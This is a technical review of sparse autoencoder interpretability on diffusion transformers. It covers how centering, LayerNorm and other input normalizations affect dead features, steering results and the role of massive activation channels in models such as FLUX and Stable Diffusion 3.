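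At block 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, most features stayed unused in every setting. The uncentered JumpReLU SAE used 0.3% of its dictionary, about 55 features, and an average of 51 were active at each token, so nearly every feature in use fired at nearly every token. The SAE still reached an explained variance of 0.9993, though part of that score may come from the constant offset, which the researchers' pooled formula counts as variance. The offset is probably not the whole problem, because centering left most of the dictionary unused. More likely, a few directions hold most of the variance, as in the DNA model Evo1, where whitening worked and centering did not. Xu and colleagues did not test whitening.

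### High reconstruction scores with few features

The uncentered TopK SAE at the same block reached an explained variance of 0.9997 while using about 280 of its features (1.5%). Since 64 features were active at each token, each of those 280 fired on almost a quarter of all tokens on average. Features that fire this often can reconstruct the activations well but are unlikely to represent specific visual concepts.

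Xu and colleagues therefore also measured visual-evidence coverage, the share of 184 features sampled from each SAE that fired in at least 64 of 1,000 images. Only one of the 184 features from this SAE did. Across both networks and all five blocks, median coverage was 75.3% for mean-centered TopK SAEs and 6.0% for mean-centered JumpReLU SAEs.

Explained variance barely reflects these differences. At block 26 of Nitro-1-PixArt, mean centering raised TopK utilization from 56.3% to 100%, but explained variance rose only from 0.9428 to 0.9450. In all 30 matched pairs, the SAE at block 26 had higher utilization but lower explained variance than the one at block 2. The explained variance scores for LayerNorm are not comparable with the others, because Xu and colleagues computed them on the normalized inputs and give no raw-space values.

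The features that mean centering adds seem to be about as interpretable as the rest. For each feature with enough evidence, the researchers compared the DINOv3 embeddings of the 64 image patches that activated it most strongly. At block 8 of SANA-Sprint, centering raised TopK coverage from 25.5% to 46.7%, while the average similarity between a feature's patches fell only from 0.226 to 0.219. If the added features had responded to unrelated patches, the average should have fallen much more.

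TopK gives the cleanest comparison of the input settings. For L1 and JumpReLU, Xu and colleagues tuned the sparsity penalty separately for each setting, but the number of active features per token still ranged from 51 to 226, so differences between those SAEs partly reflect sparsity.

### Does steering improve?

Steering means adding a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream to change the image. Xu and colleagues tested it at block 14 on 1,000 cases, such as turning a dress red. They represented each feature by the average embedding of the image patches that activate it most, using SigLIP 2, which places images and text in a common space. They then retrieved the feature whose embedding was most similar to that of a text query. In contrastive retrieval, the query is the difference between two embeddings, such as "red dress" minus "dress", to give the color more weight than the object.

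A feature was searchable if it fired in at least 64 of 10,000 images. The steering gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the query, multiplied by 1,000. The table shows the gains with contrastive retrieval. Geometric-median centering and mean centering gave similar results.

| SAE type and setting | SANA-Sprint, searchable | SANA-Sprint, gain | Nitro-1-PixArt, searchable | Nitro-1-PixArt, gain |
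|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, none | 3,661 | 31.1 | 1,583 | 22.6 |
| L1, mean centering | 15,754 | 33.4 | 6,983 | 21.7 |
| L1, LayerNorm | 3,188 | 30.8 | 1,422 | 22.0 |
| L1, RMS scaling | 3,432 | 30.1 | 1,567 | 22.6 |
| TopK, none | 14,206 | 32.1 | 12,411 | 18.5 |
| TopK, mean centering | 18,298 | 31.7 | 18,189 | 18.5 |
| TopK, LayerNorm | 14,660 | 30.4 | 14,081 | 20.9 |
| TopK, RMS scaling | 10,041 | 31.8 | 10,317 | 18.1 |
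| JumpReLU, none | 2,255 | 25.6 | 645 | 17.6 |
| JumpReLU, mean centering | 4,397 | 31.1 | 1,726 | 21.3 |
| JumpReLU, LayerNorm | 1,765 | 26.8 | 373 | 16.2 |
| JumpReLU, RMS scaling | 1,995 | 29.2 | 585 | 17.5 |

In L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, centering multiplied the number of searchable features by 1.8 to 4.4 and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both exceptions used L1 SAEs on Nitro-1-PixArt with contrastive retrieval. In TopK SAEs, which already had more than 12,000 searchable features, centering improved steering in three of 12 comparisons, worsened it in seven and left it unchanged to one decimal place in two.

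Having more searchable features does not guarantee better steering. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the uncentered L1 SAE steered better with 1,583 searchable features than the mean-centered TopK SAE did with 18,189. Retrieval picks a feature by the images that activate it, but adding that feature's direction may not produce the same content.

The 22 successes are also not fully independent, because they come from only eight pairs of centered and uncentered SAEs. Xu and colleagues tested each pair with two retrieval methods and, for SANA, in two generators. The paper's error bars show variation across three image-generation seeds but not between training runs.

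The absolute gains are probably too high, because the researchers tried ten strengths in each case and kept the one with the highest SigLIP 2 similarity. Even a random direction could show some gain under this selection, and the benchmark table doesn't include one as a control. A direction computed from the activations of an image that already showed the requested change reached 38.8 on SANA-Sprint and 29.0 on Nitro-1-PixArt, and the best single features reached 86% and 78% of these values.

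### Converting a direction back to the residual stream

An SAE trained on normalized inputs learns directions in the normalized space, but an intervention has to change the raw token. If the normalization is x = A(h − m), with the same matrix A and vector m for every token, a change δx in the normalized space corresponds to

δh = A⁻¹ δx

in the residual stream. The vector m and the SAE's biases cancel because they are the same before and after the change. For a decoder direction d, this gives:

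| Normalization | Raw direction |
|---|---|
| Centering | d, unchanged |
| RMS scaling by s | s · d, which points the same way |
| Standardizing each channel | dᵢ multiplied by channel i's standard deviation |
| PCA whitening | the weight on each principal component multiplied by that component's standard deviation |
| LayerNorm | no single raw direction for all tokens |

Converting a direction back from standardized or whitened activations can turn it sharply towards a massive channel. In FLUX, channel 1446 has a spread of about 8.5 and a typical channel about 0.2, using the same reading of Gan and colleagues' figures as before. A direction with equal weights in these two channels after standardization therefore has about 42 times as much weight in channel 1446 once converted back, so steering with it would mostly change that channel.

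After training, the normalization can be folded into the SAE's weights so that the SAE accepts and returns raw activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes this step for language-model SAEs, using a fixed mean and standard deviation.

This doesn't work for LayerNorm because its mean and divisor differ between tokens. The tokens (1, 2, 3) and (11, 21, 31) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the normalized vector alone doesn't determine the original. For plain reconstruction, saving each token's mean and divisor solves the problem. In a similar normalization test on language models, Delisle and Tan stored each token's mean and norm and restored them afterwards.

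All LayerNorm outputs have a mean of zero and practically the same length. Editing one by adding a direction usually changes both, so there is generally no raw token that LayerNorm would map to exactly the edited vector. An SAE trained on these outputs also can't learn a feature for a token's overall length or mean, because LayerNorm has already removed that information.

Xu and colleagues avoided inverting LayerNorm when steering. They subtracted the decoder direction's own average over channels, scaled the result to length one and added it to the raw token:

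h′ = h + ρ · R(t) · u

Here, u is the resulting direction, ρ is the chosen strength and R(t) is the typical length of a raw token at that timestep. The other four settings used the same formula without subtracting the average. Because u always has length one, the scale of the SAE's inputs doesn't affect the strength of the edit.

The scale did matter in a second experiment, where they tried to remove artistic styles such as Van Gogh's by changing the strength of one feature. They adapted the editing rule from SAeUron, a U-Net method by Cywiński and Deja (2025). The rule multiplies the feature's activation by the negative of its average activation on images in the target style. If RMS scaling halves all inputs, it also halves this multiplier, which makes the edit weaker even if the feature is the same. For LayerNorm SAEs, they normalized the edited vector again and then restored the original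 token's mean and standard deviation.

The results fit this explanation. With TopK on SANA-Sprint, a style classifier no longer recognized the target style in 19.5% of images with RMS scaling, 53.8% with raw inputs and 73.5% with LayerNorm. Across the six combinations of network and SAE type, RMS scaling suppressed the target style less than raw inputs in all six, and LayerNorm suppressed it more in five. The stronger edits often damaged other styles too. In the TopK example, the classifier still recognized 96.4% of the other styles with raw inputs but only 79.5% with LayerNorm. These differences are therefore weak evidence about which normalization yields better features.

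*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) chooses the edit strength in a way that would largely remove this dependence on units. It trains a linear classifier to detect a concept in the raw activations of SDXL-Turbo, a few-step U-Net, then searches for the weakest edit after which the classifier detects the concept in at most 5% of the patches. Applying this method to Xu and colleagues' SAEs would compare the input settings at a similar degree of suppression within the edited layer.

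### From one-step student to many-step teacher

SANA-Sprint is distilled from SANA, which needs many steps per image. Xu and colleagues applied features from SANA-Sprint's SAEs to SANA without retraining. With contrastive retrieval, the average gain across the 15 SAEs fell only from 30.6 in SANA-Sprint to 28.4 in SANA. The gain from the direction computed from target images also fell, from 38.8 to 34.8, so the SAE features' share of that gain rose slightly, from 79% to 82%.

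The perceptual difference outside the edited region rose by 49% for the mean-centered TopK SAE, from 0.157 to 0.235 on LPIPS, where higher values mean less similar images. It also rose by 49% for the direction computed from target images, which doesn't use an SAE, so the teacher itself or the repeated edits over many steps probably caused the increase.

This test covers only the SAE's decoder, because the teacher's activations never passed through the encoder. The researchers selected features from the student's images and added their decoder directions to the teacher's activations, so any mismatch between the two networks' average activations had no effect. Reading or suppressing features in the teacher would require the encoder to work on the teacher's activations too. A massive channel whose average changes over the timesteps could then make features activate at the wrong times.

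In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested the encoder on U-Nets. They trained SAEs on SDXL-Turbo with one step per image, then measured reconstruction in its four-step version and in the original SDXL with 20 steps. Explained variance stayed high throughout, and after the first few steps the active features changed little from one step to the next. Classifier-free guidance in SDXL runs the network both with and without the prompt, and a feature added to both runs largely cancelled out. To steer SDXL, they therefore added the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

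They also trained an SAE on one-step FLUX.1-schnell and used its features in the four-step version and in 25-step FLUX.1-dev. The example images show clear changes, but the paper gives no scores for them.

### FLUX and PixArt-α

Feature death in FLUX was about as severe as in Xu and colleagues' worst cases. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of FLUX.1-schnell at pure noise. Without normalization, more than 99% of features were dead, with or without the auxiliary loss AuxK. Fewer than 1,000 features were alive, although the SAEs could still explain more than 60% of the variance. With PCA whitening, fewer than 30% of features were dead.

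Shabalin and colleagues attribute the dead features to variance being concentrated in a few dozen principal components. They noticed that the dominant directions align with individual channels and suggested a link to the outlier dimensions of language models. Massive channels would produce this pattern. But whitening also removes the average, which could by itself explain many of the dead features. For an SAE with 64,000 features and 64 active, the size used in the paper's interpretability tests, Simon and colleagues' formula predicts 97% dead features at the start of training if γ is 3.6, the rough estimate for FLUX. However, that estimate applies to a cleaner timestep, and massive activations are smaller at pure noise.

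Shabalin and colleagues also report that subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation worked about as well as whitening. Correlations between channels are therefore probably not the main problem. Training one more SAE with centering alone would show whether FLUX needs any rescaling.

Anyone reusing the method should check the paper's formula for converting reconstructions back to raw activations. It multiplies the SAE's output by the standard deviations, but then adds each mean divided by its standard deviation instead of the mean itself. For a component with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 4, it would add 10 instead of 40. This is probably a misprint, and it doesn't affect steering directions, because the mean cancels.

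*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) makes the normalization depend on the timestep. Before encoding activations from PixArt-α, the SAE multiplies each channel by a scale and adds a shift, both initialized from PixArt-α's AdaLN. If the scale is small in massive channels, as Gan and colleagues' plots suggest, multiplying by it should shrink those channels from the start of training. On validation data, the change reduced the mean squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions from 0.935 to 0.944. Huang and colleagues periodically revived inactive features, so any effect of the scale and shift on feature death would be hard to isolate.

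Their headline cosine similarity of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average vector has a length of about 45, and subtracting it leaves vectors of length about 15, so an SAE that always returned the average would score about 0.95. The average may be smaller in PixArt-α, but the paper doesn't report this baseline. The SAE is also not very sparse. About 3,700 of its 73,728 features (5%) contribute to each reconstruction, compared with 64 in Xu and colleagues' TopK SAEs.

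### Can U-Net and DiT results be compared?

At first sight, SAEs seem to work much better on U-Nets. Surkov and colleagues found no dead features in SDXL-Turbo, and they describe no input normalization apart from the SAE's own trainable bias. But the published studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the U-Net:

| | Surkov and colleagues | Shabalin and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
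|---|---|---|---|
| Network | SDXL-Turbo (U-Net) | FLUX.1-schnell (DiT) | SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt (DiTs) |
| Vectors | Change made by one block | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Features in the SAE | 640 or 5,120 | Up to at least 64,000 | 18,432 |
| Training vectors | 384 million collected per block | 30 million | About 410 million |
| Window for counting a feature as inactive | 10 million vectors | Not stated | 256,000 vectors |
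| Inactive without normalization | None | Over 99% | 2–99.7% |

The most important difference is probably the choice of training vectors. Surkov and colleagues recorded a transformer block's output minus its input, which excludes what earlier blocks have accumulated. Suppose that 28 FLUX blocks each add the same average vector plus independent variation. The average then grows 28-fold, while the spread grows only by a factor of √28, or about 5.3. A γ of 3.6 in the residual stream would correspond to about 0.7 in a single block's contribution, too small for the average vector to cause many dead features. SAEs trained on a DiT's block updates might therefore also have few dead features.

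Surkov and colleagues' SAE for FLUX uses such updates from layer 18. Counting its dead features would be a quick first test, but this layer may not be typical, because they chose it partly for having larger activations than other layers.

The SDXL-Turbo SAEs, with 5,120 features and ten active at a time, explained 59 to 74% of the variance, far less than most of Xu and colleagues' SAEs. These scores are also hard to compare, because ten active features can reconstruct less than 64 can, and the block updates used for the SDXL-Turbo SAEs contain less of the constant offset that raises the pooled score.

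Yeung and colleagues' SAEs differ even more, because they encode whole sequences of timesteps. The inputs are also standardized a second time, after subtracting the part predicted from the previous timestep, so that neither the first activation nor a later remainder dominates the loss. This removes constant offsets before training, so these SAEs can't show whether U-Net activations need centering.

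A fair comparison would require training the same TopK SAE on residual streams and on block updates from both kinds of network, with and without centering. If the dead features appeared mainly in the uncentered residual streams of both networks, the choice of vectors would explain the published gap. If they appeared only in the DiT, the architecture or its massive channels would be the more likely cause.

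## What information is lost when the channels are damped or removed?

Centering keeps every difference between tokens, AdaLN shrinks the differences within a massive channel, and channel discard deletes them. How much useful information discarding removes depends on what those differences contain, and published findings conflict. In their correspondence paper, Gan and colleagues wrote that massive channels hold little local information. A few months later, they wrote that the channels drive fine detail but barely affect content. Turri and colleagues concluded that the largest channels carry the main subject and much of the prompt's meaning.

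### Small spread compared with what?

The claim of little local information rests on each channel's spread relative to its own mean, which is about 1% for the massive channel of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1,300% for the tenth-ranked one. This ratio doesn't measure information. If someone added 1,000 to a channel at every patch, its relative spread would become tiny, but subtracting the 1,000 would restore the original values exactly. A channel with a mean of zero has an infinite relative spread, however faint its variation. Absolute spread is a better guide, and it gives a different answer for FLUX:

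| Massive channel | Spread | Spread relative to the channel's mean | Spread relative to the tenth-ranked channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, channel 676 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.2 times |
| FLUX, channel 154 | 3.99 | 10% | 1.3 times |
| FLUX, channel 1446 | 8.50 | 27% | 2.7 times |

If the published spreads are variances, the two FLUX channels still vary more than the tenth-ranked channel, so discarding them removes more variation than discarding two ordinary channels would. Channel 676 varies only modestly and is one of 2,432 channels, so discarding it is unlikely to matter much.

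Variation in the massive channels can still be noise or repeat what other channels contain. In their 2026 extension, Gan and colleagues argued against discarding the massive channels. But adding these channels' normalized maps barely improved matching, so the other channels probably already contain most of their useful information.

Some of the variation also reflects a token's position rather than its content. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied four video DiTs, each with one dominant channel. In Wan2.1-1.3B, this channel reaches about 60 times the median. Its values were about 19% larger in the first frame of the compressed video than in later frames, and slightly larger along the edges of each frame.

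The peaks occur where the video autoencoder pads its input, so the tokens there contain less of the video. When Cheng and colleagues gave the DiT's middle rows the position codes of the edge rows, the peaks moved to the middle, although the tokens stayed in place. Such a pattern interferes with matching, and subtracting one average for all positions would not remove it. Image DiTs may have a similar pattern if their autoencoders also pad the borders.

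### Zeroing one channel in one block

Gan and colleagues tested whether the generator uses channel 810 of Stable Diffusion 3, which the channel's spread alone can't show. They set the channel to zero at the output of a single block and let the remaining blocks run normally. They then compared the resulting images with the originals on four automatic scores. A win rate of 0.5 would mean the altered image scored higher as often as the original.

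| Score | What it estimates | Win rate of the altered images |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP score | Match between image and prompt | 0.462 |
| CLIP score | Match between image and prompt | 0.512 |
| HPSv2.1 | Human preference | 0.028 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Visual appeal | 0.078 |

In the example images, objects, colours and layout remain, but textures and small parts such as eyes and hair deteriorate. Zeroing a randomly chosen ordinary channel caused almost no visible change.

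The content result is convincing for this intervention. The detail result depends more on the example images than on the scores, because HPSv2.1 and LAION-Aesthetics measure how good an image looks overall, and unnatural colours or a general blur would also lower those scores. Gan and colleagues don't say which block they used for the win rates, although they used block 6 of 24 for most of their other work on this model.

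A sampling method called Detail Guidance makes a second, degraded prediction by suppressing the massive channels, then pushes the normal prediction away from it. Without classifier-free guidance, this raised the BLIP score of Stable Diffusion 3 from 66.74 to 76.52, a surprisingly large gain in prompt alignment if the channels affect only detail. Pushing away from any worse prediction may have the same effect, so the gain doesn't prove that the channels carry content.

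The later version of the method further complicates the original claim because it leaves the massive channels almost intact at the noisiest steps, where Gan and colleagues say the channels help form global structure, and suppresses them almost completely near the end. This schedule scored 28.65 on HPSv2.1, against 27.16 with a fixed amount of suppression. The claim about detail would be easier to reconcile with Turri and colleagues' results if it were restricted to the later steps.

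### Zeroing the largest channels everywhere

Turri and colleagues zeroed the k largest channels at every layer and denoising step, and varied k. With each of their five models, they generated 5,000 images, five images for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Image quality and prompt alignment fell sharply, far more than when they zeroed the lowest-ranked channels. The same pattern held for more complex prompts.

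Four of these models process text and image tokens in separate streams, and Turri and colleagues altered the largest channels in one stream at a time. Prompt alignment fell by a similar amount in both cases, but image quality fell more when they altered the image stream. The largest channels in the image stream therefore matter for producing a plausible picture as well as for following the prompt.

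### Outlining and transplanting the subject

In a second experiment, Turri and colleagues examined what the largest channels contain without modifying the network. They took the 12 largest channels at each image token and used k-means clustering on them to divide the tokens into two groups. They labelled the group with the higher normalized activations as the subject, then compared the resulting mask with one from a separate segmentation network.

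On FLUX.2-klein, the agreement peaked at an mIoU of about 0.5 at layer 10. The 12 lowest-ranked channels scored about 0.2, and random channels scored in between. These figures are averages over 1,600 prompts.

A mask that assigns each token by a coin flip would score about 0.3, because this mIoU averages the overlap for subject and background. The largest channels, at 0.5, therefore locate the subject, but only roughly. The score of 0.2 is worse than chance, possibly because the labelling rule often picked the background as the subject. So some of the gap between 0.5 and 0.2 may come from labelling rather than from how well the channels separate the two regions.

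In the third experiment, Turri and colleagues moved activations between images. They generated a source and a target image from the same noise but different prompts. While generating the target, they replaced the values of selected channels in the middle layers with the source's values, but only inside the source's subject mask. The merged images often showed the source's subject in the target's scene, with scale and lighting that fit the scene.

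Turri and colleagues' preferred setting transplants far more than 12 channels, with 1,024 in four models and 512 in SANA 1.5. In FLUX.1, 1,024 channels are a third of the total, and nearly all of those 1,024 are ordinary by the 100-times rule. As a control, they also transplanted the 1,024 lowest-ranked channels and 1,024 random ones. The table shows how similar the merged image was to the source, measured with DINOv2 features. Without any transplant, the source and target images score only about 3 to 5.

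| Model | Highest-ranked channels | Lowest-ranked channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 42.4 | 34.0 | 22.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.4 | 30.3 | 36.7 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 58.0 | 51.2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 48.6 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| SANA 1.5 | 71.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 |

The highest-ranked channels transferred the most in every model, but the transfer depended on them only in Qwen-Image. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA 1.5, the lowest-ranked channels transferred nearly as much of the source, so information about the subject is evidently spread over many channels in these two models. The experiment is weak evidence about the one or two massive channels because it doesn't isolate them.

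### How far do the methods explain the disagreement?

Gan and colleagues and Turri and colleagues both write about massive activations, but their experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Gan and colleagues, zeroing | Turri and colleagues, zeroing | Turri and colleagues, transplanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | One in Stable Diffusion 3 | The k largest, for various k | 1,024 or 512 |
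| Layers | One block | All | Middle third |
| Selection | Fixed channel with a visible spike | Largest absolute mean in each image and layer | Largest absolute mean in each image and layer |
| New value | Zero | Zero | Value from another image |

The number of layers at which the channel is changed probably matters most. After a single intervention, later blocks can write to the channel again. If all 24 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 contributed equally to its final value of about 150, the 18 blocks after block 6 would restore it to about 112. Zeroing the channel at every layer prevents this recovery. The milder damage in Gan and colleagues' experiment may therefore show the effect of a channel that is too small for part of the network, rather than the effect of removing it entirely.

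How the channels are selected also matters. The median-based rule in Gan and colleagues' 2026 extension averages each channel's magnitude, while Turri and colleagues average the signed values, then take the magnitude. A channel that is +20 on the subject and −20 on an equally large background has an average magnitude of 20, but its signed values average to zero. The median rule would rank this channel high, while Turri and colleagues' rule would rank it among the lowest. This may be one reason why the lowest-ranked channels transferred so much content.

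These differences could explain the whole disagreement over content, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. The models also differ, since Gan and colleagues report their win rates for Stable Diffusion 3, which Turri and colleagues did not test.

### Zero or average?

All the zeroing experiments have a more basic problem, because setting a channel to zero removes both its variation and its average. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, zeroing channel 676 changes its value by about 44.5 at every patch, while replacing it with its average would change the value at a typical patch by only 0.5.

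The controls don't correct for this. Turri and colleagues' lowest-ranked channels have averages close to zero by definition, so zeroing them is nearly the same as replacing them with their averages. Gan and colleagues' random channels will usually have small averages too. In both studies, the massive channels therefore lose a much larger constant than the control channels do.

Losing that constant affects the whole token, because a massive channel supplies much of LayerNorm's divisor. Cheng and colleagues show that a channel of magnitude A shrinks all the other channels by a factor of

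1 / √(1 + A²/E)

where E is the sum of the squares of the other channels. With the earlier estimates for Stable Diffusion 3.5, A is 44.5 and √E is about 15, so the factor is 0.32. Zeroing the channel would make the other channels about three times as large when they enter the next layer. Zeroing both massive channels in FLUX would make the rest about five times as large. Because the scales and shifts in AdaLN stay the same, the attention and feedforward layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

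Cheng and colleagues measured this effect in Wan2.1-1.3B. They zeroed its dominant channel after block 9, at tokens in the first frame and near the start and end of each later frame. In block 10, the attention and feedforward updates at those tokens grew to 1.3–1.5 times their normal size. Setting the channel to 2.5 times its maximum instead reduced the updates to about half their normal size. The channel thus serves partly to control the size of a token's updates, and some of the lost detail in Stable Diffusion 3 may come from updates that are too strong rather than from missing information.

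Sun and colleagues ran the fairer test on language models, changing the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering tasks, and lower perplexity means better prediction of text.

| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B, WikiText perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, WikiText perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
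| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Almost all the damage from zeroing came from losing the constant value. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that this conclusion is based mainly on these two models, and tests it with the same two interventions.

There appears to be no published test on a DiT that replaces the channels' values with their average. Gan and colleagues zeroed or damped the channels, Turri and colleagues zeroed or transplanted them, and Cheng and colleagues zeroed or enlarged them. A proper test would need a separate average for each timestep and layer, since the size of the values changes during generation.

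The language-model result also shows that a network doesn't necessarily use an activation's variation, even when its absolute spread is large. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation has a spread of 141 across texts, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary activations, yet fixing it at its average did no harm. Normalization may explain this, because if one channel makes up nearly all of the length of a token's vector, increasing that channel also increases the divisor, so its normalized value hardly changes.

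For a channel of size M, with the rest of the token having length R, the share of a small change that survives normalization, compared with the same change in an ordinary channel, is

R² / (M² + R²)

The share is about 10% for channel 676 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, so replacing that channel with its average would probably do little harm. In FLUX the share is about 40% for channel 154 and 64% for channel 1446, because each of these two massive channels adds to the R of the other. The effect of replacing them with their averages is harder to predict, because much more of their variation reaches the next layer.

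In the closest experiment on DiTs, Cheng and colleagues tried to improve videos by setting the dominant channel to a single magnitude at about a fifth of the tokens, in one block during the early steps. In CogVideoX-5B and LTX-2, this magnitude was 1.2 times the largest value at any video token. The channel stayed large, but its magnitude no longer differed among the altered tokens. The total score on VBench, a video benchmark, rose slightly, from 79.34 to 79.61 for CogVideoX-5B and from 80.26 to 80.37 for LTX-2.

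Zeroing, by contrast, tended to lower video quality. This fits the language-model result, but the experiment isn't a substitute for a test that uses averages, because most tokens kept their own values and later blocks could restore some of the variation.

### Testing a probe or SAE feature by intervention

Researchers often check a probe or SAE feature by changing the activations along its direction and watching the image. If they trained the probe or SAE on activations without the massive channels, the direction has no component in those channels. Suppose a subject in FLUX raises channel 1446 by 8.5 and changes the other channels by a vector of length 10. Channel 1446 then accounts for 42% of the squared length of the full change, and an intervention along a direction learned without that channel omits this part.

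If changing a feature doesn't alter the image, the feature may be wrong, or the generator may still be getting the subject from channel 1446. If the image does change, the direction is enough to produce the effect, but the generator may also use other information. Erasing a concept has the same limitation. A probe trained on activations with the massive channels damped or removed may no longer find the concept, although a probe trained only on those channels still could.

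Centering avoids this gap because it changes only the offset. For example, the SAEs that Xu and colleagues trained on centered activations can learn directions that include the massive channels. AdaLN also keeps the channels but shrinks them, so an SAE or a probe with a weight penalty is less likely to use them.

If an edit includes the massive channels, a visible effect on the image could also come from rescaling instead of the concept. Raising the magnitude of channel 1446 in FLUX by 8.5 makes the token's vector about 10% longer, and normalization then shrinks every other channel by about the same percentage. A suitable control would change the massive channel by the same amount and the other channels in a random direction.

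How an edited activation returns to the network matters as well. An SAE trained without the massive channels reconstructs them as zero, so inserting its output directly would repeat the zeroing experiment. It is safer to add only the difference that the edit makes:

x′ = x + (x̂_edited − x̂)

Here x is the original token, and x̂ and x̂_edited are the SAE's reconstructions before and after the edit. The massive channels then keep their actual values, and any change in the image comes from the edited feature.
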